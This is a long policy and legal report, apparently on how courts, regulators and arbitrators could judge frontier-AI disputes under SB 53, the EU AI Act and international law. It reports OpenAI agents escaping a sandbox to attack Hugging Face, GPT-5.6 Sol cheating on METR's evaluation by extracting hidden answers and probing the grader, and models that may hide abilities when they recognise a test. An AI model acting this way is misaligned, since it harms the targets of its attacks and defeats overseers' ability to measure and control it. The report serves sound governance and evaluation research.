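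A judge would have had little precedent for interpreting such a text. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. They tend to interpret ambiguous penal laws in the defendant's favour, because people deserve fair warning before the state punishes them. Under SB 53, the company writes the text and the state punishes the company for breaching it, so there is a case for applying either principle. The law excuses misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

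No court has publicly decided the matter since. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February, his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents but announces no finding under SB 53.

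### How the dispute came back

The July attack on Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's February defence, at least for its newer models, because the agents had worked on their own for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asks where the safeguards were this time.

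The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July models. But he allowed that "all severity levels" might require flaws that give an attacker control over the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the agents had used any. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models met the definition.

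Later, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a newer model, Astra, was its first to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI both wrote this threshold and decided when a model had crossed it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53 since May, divides cyber risk into three tiers, and the top tier repeats the disputed phrase about severity levels. The tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", except those for models that improve themselves. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A judge could check whether OpenAI made that judgement honestly and considered the evidence, but would find it hard to say that the judgement was wrong.

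The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. It claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Romanian outlet Capital, in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, lists the releases concerned as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI denies breaking the law.

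A court could decide much of this by reading the documents. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a new frontier model. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If the company made no such estimate, or made one and published no summary, the attorney general would have a fairly good case. OpenAI's best defense is that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which may excuse a missing tier but is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing about the risk.

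### Why SB 53 did not reach the July attack

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency-services office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds, and the July attack did not clearly fit any of them:

| Kind of incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No known death or injury |
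| A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but no known death or injury followed |
| A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

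The fourth kind is the only serious possibility. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than simply breaking out, and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

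The EU's reporting duty may not have covered the same attack either, for a different reason. LawAI thought that, of the harms the AI Act lists, only harm to property could plausibly fit, and on a literal reading that means physical objects. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, so copied software could count, but the damage has to exceed $1 billion.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This definition would cover the July attack, and a court could apply most of it using network logs. The word "could" is harder to apply, because someone would have to judge what an unsuccessful attempt might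 have achieved.

One objection is that the change might protect OpenAI from competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said that large developers could afford monitoring more easily than small ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lawmakers could limit the problem by applying the duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its duty to publish a framework.

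Older, vaguer law has been easier to apply to the attack. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices, the Los Angeles Times reports. Neither depends on a count of injuries or FLOP.

### How the EU combines a rule with a standard

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider has to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

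The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but under Article 52 it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider therefore carries the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission rejects its arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its results on capability tests and its number of business users. This is a standard, and it can catch the small but capable models that the compute rule misses. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

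The Act's threshold is also easier to change than California's. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Preparing the amendment also takes time, but it doesn't require reopening the whole Act.

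Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond.

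The provider can then go to the EU's General Court, usually within two months, and later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments. They check whether it had its facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided a manifest error, but they don't normally repeat the assessment.

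Two cases under similar EU laws suggest how such challenges might go. In 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act. That law also sets numerical thresholds and gives companies a chance to rebut them, in wording much like Article 52's. ByteDance argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms, but in July 2024 the General Court found its arguments insufficient.

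The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, a label for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission counted about 83 million users, while Zalando counted about 31 million because it included only people exposed to products from outside sellers. Zalando could not show which users had seen those products, so the court accepted the higher count in September 2025. The parties disagreed about what to count even though the threshold was precise, and compute thresholds will lead to similar disputes. For example, a provider might dispute how much of the computing power it used to generate artificial training data counts toward a particular model.

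### Letting auditors apply the standard

A legislature can also leave technical judgements to outside auditors, who can change their tests without waiting for a new law. SB 53 does this only weakly. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far they were involved in a release, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that they were not involved at all. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' input.

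Two bills introduced in California in 2025 proposed a larger role for third parties. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. According to Crowell & Moring, California has since passed laws on validating AI auditors, and Illinois, whose SB 315 concerns frontier developers, requires safety audits.

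The legal effect of an audit matters as much as its quality. If a certificate is only evidence of reasonable care, a court can still find that the auditor missed something. But if it is a complete defence, the auditor has in practice decided the case before the accident, without hearing from the injured person. A complete defence would give developers certainty, but also a strong reason to choose the most lenient auditor they could find.

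Europe has had trouble with private certifiers before. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality controls. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after the scandal broke. An AI auditing law would at least need to specify what auditors may inspect, who appoints and pays them, and when they are liable for a bad certificate. It would also have to make certificates expire when the model changes, since an audit of one version may provide little evidence about the next.

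### How old words can cover new facts

International courts sometimes have to apply texts that are more than a century old, and they have developed ways of letting the meaning change. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered only goods for trade, so Costa Rican boats could not carry tourists. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and held that commerce now includes carrying passengers.

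The court presumes that the parties to a treaty intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, they must have known its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty runs for a very long time or has no end date. Judge Leonid Skotnikov disagreed with this reasoning but accepted the result on tourists, because Costa Rican boats had carried them for at least a decade without any protest from Nicaragua. Even under the new meaning, the court refused to let Costa Rica use the river for police patrols.

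In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the UN's law-of-the-sea tribunal gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore or mine the deep seabed. These states must exercise "due diligence", meaning they must make a serious effort to prevent harm but need not guarantee success. The chamber called this "a variable concept" because measures that are diligent today may not be enough in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and because riskier activities require more care.

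The chamber also applied this idea to an older regulation. Rules adopted in 2000 for one type of seabed mineral did not mention best environmental practices, while rules adopted in 2010 for another type did. The chamber thought the older rules should be interpreted in light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to, so sponsoring states could face the stricter requirement under both.

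A term such as "adequate safeguards" could evolve in the same way, and what was adequate for a chatbot in 2023 might be inadequate for a swarm of hacking agents in 2026. A judge can't do this with 10²⁵. However inefficient training was when legislators chose the number, the court cannot read it as 10²⁴, so the law needs a procedure for changing it. (Thresholds in a treaty raise the further question of which states must agree to the change.)

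When the meaning of a standard changes over time, a developer may not learn that its precautions have become inadequate until a court rules against it. Courts can reduce this unfairness by asking what a careful developer would have known when the developer made its decision, rather than what everyone learned from the accident. Regulators would still need to publish guidance so that developers know what to do in the coming months.

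### Courts and the release cycle

A standard can adapt only when someone applies it, and court cases are slow compared with AI development. The median model to take the lead in capability keeps it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change several times during most cases:

| Proceeding | Time to decision | Changes of leading model, at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's temporary injunction in San Francisco | 17 days | None |
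| Anthropic's final judgment in San Francisco | 5½ months | 3 |
| ByteDance's challenge to its EU designation | 8 months | 5 |
| The seabed advisory opinion | Nearly 9 months | 5 |
| Musk v. OpenAI, up to the verdict | 21 months | 13 |
| Zalando's challenge to its EU designation | 26 months | 16 |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua | 45 months | 28 |

The comparison is rough, since some leads are much longer than the median. An older case can also still be worth deciding after a new model takes the lead. If a hospital sues over damage that a model caused in July, a court can assess the precautions the developer had in place then, however many models have come out since. Delay does far more to undermine an order about future conduct. A court may rule that a model is too dangerous to release after the developer has already replaced it and competitors offer something stronger.

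Courts can sometimes act within the seven weeks, as Anthropic's injunction shows, but Judge Lin did not have to measure what Claude could do. In the EU, filing a challenge does not suspend the Commission's decision. ByteDance asked for a suspension and did not get one, so it had to start complying before the court ruled. For a safety rule, the advantage is that precautions apply during the litigation. However, a mistaken designation could burden a developer for a model's whole commercial life, even if the developer eventually wins.

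## How can a judge or panel establish what a model can do?

Unlike Judge Lin, a judge who must decide whether a model exceeds a legal limit will need experts to test it. Their evidence may not settle the question. In 2026, two independent testers each published very different scores for a single model, and neither had made a mistake.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, expresses a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the method. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results, roughly of this form:

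*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

In this formula, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The hours are human working time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so an 11-hour horizon does not mean the model ran for 11 hours.

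In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would grade the final one. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

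| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of handling cheating attempts has a drawback. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. The interval became so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

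METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That evidence is a reasonable basis for an expert's opinion, but opposing lawyers would attack it if OpenAI were a party to the case.

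### A legal limit of 24 hours

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, and a regulator accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Suppose also that the court demanded proof with 95% confidence and accepted METR's usual scoring rule, which gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, because the interval extends well below and well above 24 hours, so the regulator couldn't prove that the model exceeded the limit and OpenAI couldn't prove that it was under it.

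The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", makes a clear answer easier to reach. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, METR's intervals imply these results:

| Treatment of cheating | Chance that the horizon exceeds 24 hours | If the court wants 95% confidence | If the court wants "more likely than not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 12% | Whoever has the burden loses | OpenAI wins |
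| Leave those attempts out | About 89% | Whoever has the burden loses | The regulator wins |

Under the ordinary civil standard, the winner therefore depends on the scoring rule. A judge who found both rules equally convincing would put the chance at about 50%, so the burden of proof would again decide the case.

Lawmakers can choose who carries the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the EU's milder AI Act, a provider can sell a model above the compute threshold without showing that it poses no systemic risk, but must show this to escape the extra duties. A good argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it knows its model best and decides whether to release it. But failed attempts to elicit an ability can't prove that a model lacks it, so a rule as strict as the one for medicines could block harmless models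 indefinitely. A law could instead shift the burden to the developer once the regulator has shown a serious sign of danger, such as a confidence interval that includes the limit.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives OpenAI's model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games, for each score.

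In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for the model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. Within each harness, ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
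|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A law that set a limit of, say, 80% on this benchmark would have to name the harness. Even that might not be enough, because scores in the Standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

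Developers already argue over such settings. In July, OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low official scores and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. A good cross-examination would quickly expose that error.

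The choice between the harnesses is partly a legal question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. If a law is meant to protect the public from what users can do with a model, the Provider Adapter fits better, because users get those features. A judge can make that choice from the law's purpose without knowing much about machine learning.

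Tools that other people might add are harder to allow for. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, and the model built programs for individual games, including one that tracked moving guards in a maze. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Someone may build better tools after the trial, so a test can show that a model can do something but can't establish the most it will ever do.

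### Evidence in the developer's hands

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed "substantial situational awareness". A model that recognised a court's test could perform below its ability, and the court would underestimate it. METR could look for signs of this because OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR warns that future models that show fewer signs of misbehaviour may have learned to hide it, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

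Outside testers have only the access the developer gives them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR reports that this review didn't alter its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned for AGI would have needed better terms than METR had.

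A judge can improve on those terms by ordering the developer to preserve the disputed version of the model and let the other side's experts test it. If the developer deletes that version or refuses access, the judge can often assume that the evidence would have gone against it. (Inspectors working under a treaty would have no such judge behind them unless the treaty provided one.)

Testing could expose trade secrets, but American courts already manage that risk in patent cases. An expert often reads the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, under a court order not to use the knowledge elsewhere. To test a frontier model, the expert must also run it many times, with different prompts and tools, probably on the developer's own hardware. The developer could then learn from the logs which weaknesses the other side was looking for, unless the court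 barred the developer's lawyers from reading them.

### Court experts and special masters

In the United States, each side usually hires its own experts, and the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, federal judges have considered whether others can test a method, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. Jurs (2010) argues in *Science Court* that the decision made judges' scientific expertise more important, because they now have to assess the science directly. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol might not survive such a review, since METR itself rejects them as measurements. If the judge excluded them, the party with the burden of proof would lose its main evidence.

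Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, but judges rarely do so. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed one.

Neutral experts can help courts resolve scientific disputes, as they did in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that the implants caused diseases of the immune system. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support the claims, which badly weakened thousands of lawsuits. But Pointer's panel could draw on many published studies of women with implants. Experts on a new AI model might have to produce the data themselves, which can be expensive. The 12 ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table above cost about $360,000 in total. The experts might also have to report much sooner than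 Pointer's panel did, because a model may lose its lead within weeks.

A special master can do more than an expert witness, but the law limits what a judge may delegate to one. In 1997 a federal judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a dispute over whether Microsoft's browser was an integrated part of Windows 95. Microsoft objected, and in 1998 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the appointment because the judge had given Lessig the central questions of the case without the company's consent. A federal judge who asked a master to decide whether a model had crossed a legal threshold would risk the same result. The judge could more safely ask the master to supervise the testing and settle arguments over access.

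### Inspection under the JAMS rules

Companies that choose arbitration can agree on the testing procedure in advance. Under the AI rules of JAMS (2024), only experts may inspect a model, its software or its training data. The disclosing party sets up a secure environment for the inspection, and the experts can't remove any material or information from it. The other side and its lawyers therefore depend on what the experts tell them.

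JAMS changed the rules soon after introducing them. Under the April 2024 version, the parties chose the experts jointly, or the arbitrator chose them if the parties couldn't agree. The experts answered only the arbitrator's questions. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* objected that a party could not present its own expert on the system in dispute, and that the arbitrator would need to know enough to ask the right questions.

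Under the current rules, which took effect that June, the arbitrator appoints an expert only if both sides ask for one. This meets the objection but makes a contest between hired experts more likely. If both sides do want a neutral expert, the arbitrator must look first on a list that JAMS maintains. O'Neal and Artigliere report in *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* that JAMS had not yet published that list in December 2024.

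A protective order applies automatically. As O'Neal and Artigliere explain, a party can mark material "Confidential" or "Highly Confidential", and experts and witnesses must sign an acknowledgment of the order before they receive it. No one may use what they learn for anything but that case. The parties and their lawyers must also keep the proceedings and the award secret, whereas the standard JAMS rules bind only JAMS and the arbitrator to secrecy.

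Expert evidence must be complete within 105 days of the first procedural conference, the hearing should start within 135 days, and the award is due 30 days after the hearing closes. The arbitrator can extend the first two deadlines for good cause. If a party disobeys an order to disclose something, the arbitrator can infer that the evidence would have hurt its case and, in extreme cases, decide the issue against it. This provision is probably the most useful one in a dispute about capability, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

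The inspection clause seems to suit source code better than a frontier model. Testers would have to work in an environment the developer built, which might differ from the one customers use and might help a model recognise that it is being tested. The ban on removing information would also need an exception for test results, since the experts couldn't otherwise write a useful report. JAMS lets parties agree on their own procedures, so a careful contract could fix both problems by specifying the harness, the tools and the scoring rule before any dispute.

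### The science court

The idea of having scientists judge technical disputes is much older than these rules. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. It would advise policymakers, not replace ordinary courts. Its main principles, according to Jurs, were to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, separate the roles of judge and advocate, and publish its findings. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination. He wanted the judges to be scientists from neighbouring fields, who would understand the evidence but be less likely to have made up their minds.

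A presidential task force that Kantrowitz chaired worked out the details of the proposed science court in 1976. The opposing scientists would first list the facts on which they agreed, and the judges would hear argument about the rest. The judges could also report that the evidence supported no finding. According to *Proposed Science Court*, an article from the time, a finding would hold only until new evidence arose. That would be a sensible rule for findings about AI models too.

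Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values, because choosing which facts matter is already a political decision. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk similarly argues in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that people can't debate the science apart from its use. She also found Kantrowitz's design elitist. Others said that anyone competent to judge a dispute would already have taken a side, that advocates would try to win rather than find the truth, and that an official verdict could stifle dissent and cut off research funding for minority views.

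Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, rejects the objection about separating facts from values. He had served on the task force and helped run small trials of the science court, and he reports no serious trouble keeping the two apart. People could ask whether chemicals leaking from a waste site had made the neighbours ill without deciding what to do for them. Many questions about AI are similar, such as what Astra scores in a named harness. But the critics have a point about whether METR should count cheating as failure, because that depends partly on what the score is for.

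The science court came close to being fully tested. About 250 people attended a conference on it in Virginia in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter, who then replaced Gerald Ford as president, had supported the principle, but his administration had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and their opponents never agreed to one, and the attempt had failed by spring 1978. Kantrowitz later complained that Washington did not want an institution that "might not be easy to control".

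Mazur's own trial also concerned power lines. Scientists on both sides in New York State had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their differences directly. Mazur asked them to exchange written lists of claims, and rewording the claims resolved some disagreements. Across the trials he describes, few disputes remained at the end, and nobody could settle those with the available data. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary and that a referee could draw up the lists of agreed and disputed facts.

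Such a list would help in a case like GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two sides' experts could probably agree on most of the test runs and many of the instances of cheating, and disagree mainly about how to score them. Mazur thought such a list would be useful to policymakers, but a court has to rule for one side or the other, so it still needs a judge and a burden of proof for the questions nobody can answer.

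Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side was reluctant. A developer whose model is already on sale would have little reason to volunteer for a science court, so an AI science court would probably need legal power to compel developers to take part.

### Contested science at the International Court of Justice

International judges have faced the same difficulty with even less technical help. In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay at the ICJ, claiming that a pulp mill was polluting the river between them. Each side had some of its scientists appear as counsel, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The court expressed concern about this, according to International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*.

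In the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina argued that the treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, which moved the burden of proof to Uruguay. Uruguay strongly objected. The court held that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden. It ruled by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay could keep operating the mill, because Argentina had not proved that the mill discharged harmful pollutants, as Environmental Protection's *ICJ* (2010) reports. Argentina did win on the claim that Uruguay had authorised the mill without proper notification, which the judges could establish from documents.

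*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argued that the court had no sound basis for its scientific findings and should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. The dissenters wrote that judges could not tell without help whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model was the better way to study how a river flows. A judge choosing between METR's scoring rules would be in much the same position. The ICJ has since used its power to appoint experts, for example in 2016, when it sent two to examine a disputed stretch of coast between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

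In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court heard the scientists properly and asked them a more manageable question. The whaling convention allows states to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia claimed that Japan's research programme was really commercial whaling. Each party's experts testified as witnesses, and the other side's lawyers cross-examined them.

The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to the goals Japan had set for it. They declined to define scientific research or decide whether the programme was good science. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it took only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, but it did not revise its goals or sample sizes. It had not seriously studied whether it could rely more on non-lethal methods.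 The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on its data. The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

A court could examine a developer's capability evaluation in the same way. If OpenAI claimed that a model was under a 24-hour limit, the judge could ask whether the company had chosen the scoring rule before seeing the results, tested the model with the tools customers would have, and explained why the results supported its claim. The judge could answer those questions from documents and cross-examination, without measuring the model again. This would expose a careless or dishonest evaluation, but it would not detect a model that had hidden its abilities during a careful one.

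## Can one state take another to court over AI?

The ICJ could examine Japan's whaling programme because Australia and Japan had both agreed in advance to let other states sue them there. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have not agreed to this, so a government worried about the AI race between them would struggle to get a case before the court.

### How the ICJ gets jurisdiction

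All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). But the court can hear a dispute between states only if each of them has also consented, either to that case or to a whole class of cases.

Two governments can send a single dispute to the court by special agreement. Malaysia and Singapore did this over Pedra Branca, a tiny island, and the court ruled in 2008 that it belonged to Singapore. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs publishes model wording for such agreements, including a clause that defines the dispute. This method suits governments that want to end a dispute and can accept losing it. Few governments would feel that way about a technology they think their security depends on.

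States can also consent by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the court. Many treaties let a state opt out of that clause when it joins. Sudan brought a case accusing the United Arab Emirates of supporting genocide by arming a militia, but the Emirates had opted out of the dispute clause in the Genocide Convention. CIL (2025), a bulletin from the National University of Singapore, reports that in May 2025 the judges voted 14 to 2 that they could not consider Sudan's request for urgent measures, and 9 to 7 to drop the case. They added that states must obey the convention whether or not a court can hear a case about it.

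The broadest form of consent is a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts 75 states with such declarations, including Iceland, which made its own in February 2026. That is just under two-fifths of the UN's members.

A declaration works only between states that have both made one, and each side can rely on the other's exceptions. Some states can also add exceptions at any time. In May 1994, Canada excluded disputes over its enforcement of fishing rules in the north-west Atlantic, and ten months later it seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction. The text of Canada's declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database also let Canada add exceptions with immediate effect by giving notice. Japan excluded disputes over marine life the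 year after it lost the whaling case. A government about to do something risky with AI could exclude disputes over it in the same way.

The UN's official register, the United Nations Treaty Collection, includes declarations that have ended as well as those in force. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still has one:

| State | Standing declaration |
|---|---|
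| United States | Made one in 1946 and gave notice in 1985 that it was ending it, after Nicaragua had sued |
| China | None. In 1972 the People's Republic disowned the one that the previous government had made in 1946 |
| Russia | Never made one, and neither did the Soviet Union |
| France | Ended its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests |
| United Kingdom | In force, with exceptions |

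Langrish, the British government's legal adviser, cites this acceptance in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court* as evidence of the country's support for the court. The acceptance also makes the UK the easiest of the five to sue over AI, and the UK is a plausible target because Google DeepMind is based in London.

A state without a declaration can still agree to a case after another state files it. France did so in 2006, when Djibouti sued it over a criminal investigation.

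### The Marshall Islands cases

The nearest precedent for a lawsuit over an AI race is the Marshall Islands' litigation over the nuclear arms race. The United States tested 67 nuclear bombs in this small Pacific state between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the ICJ against all nine states with nuclear weapons. It argued that they had a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith and were modernising their arsenals instead.

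Of the nine nuclear-armed states the Marshall Islands sued, only India, Pakistan and the UK had made standing declarations accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept jurisdiction for this case, but none did, so its claims against them, including the three largest nuclear powers, did not proceed.

The three remaining cases failed in October 2016 for a different reason. The ICJ can decide only a dispute that already exists when the claimant files. The court held that this requires evidence that the respondent knew, or must have known, that the claimant opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two statements it had made at international conferences:

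- In September 2013, it urged all nuclear states to step up their efforts towards disarmament. The court saw this as encouragement, which did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.
- In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. This was an accusation, but it did not name a state or describe what any of them had done wrong. The conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the UK did not attend.

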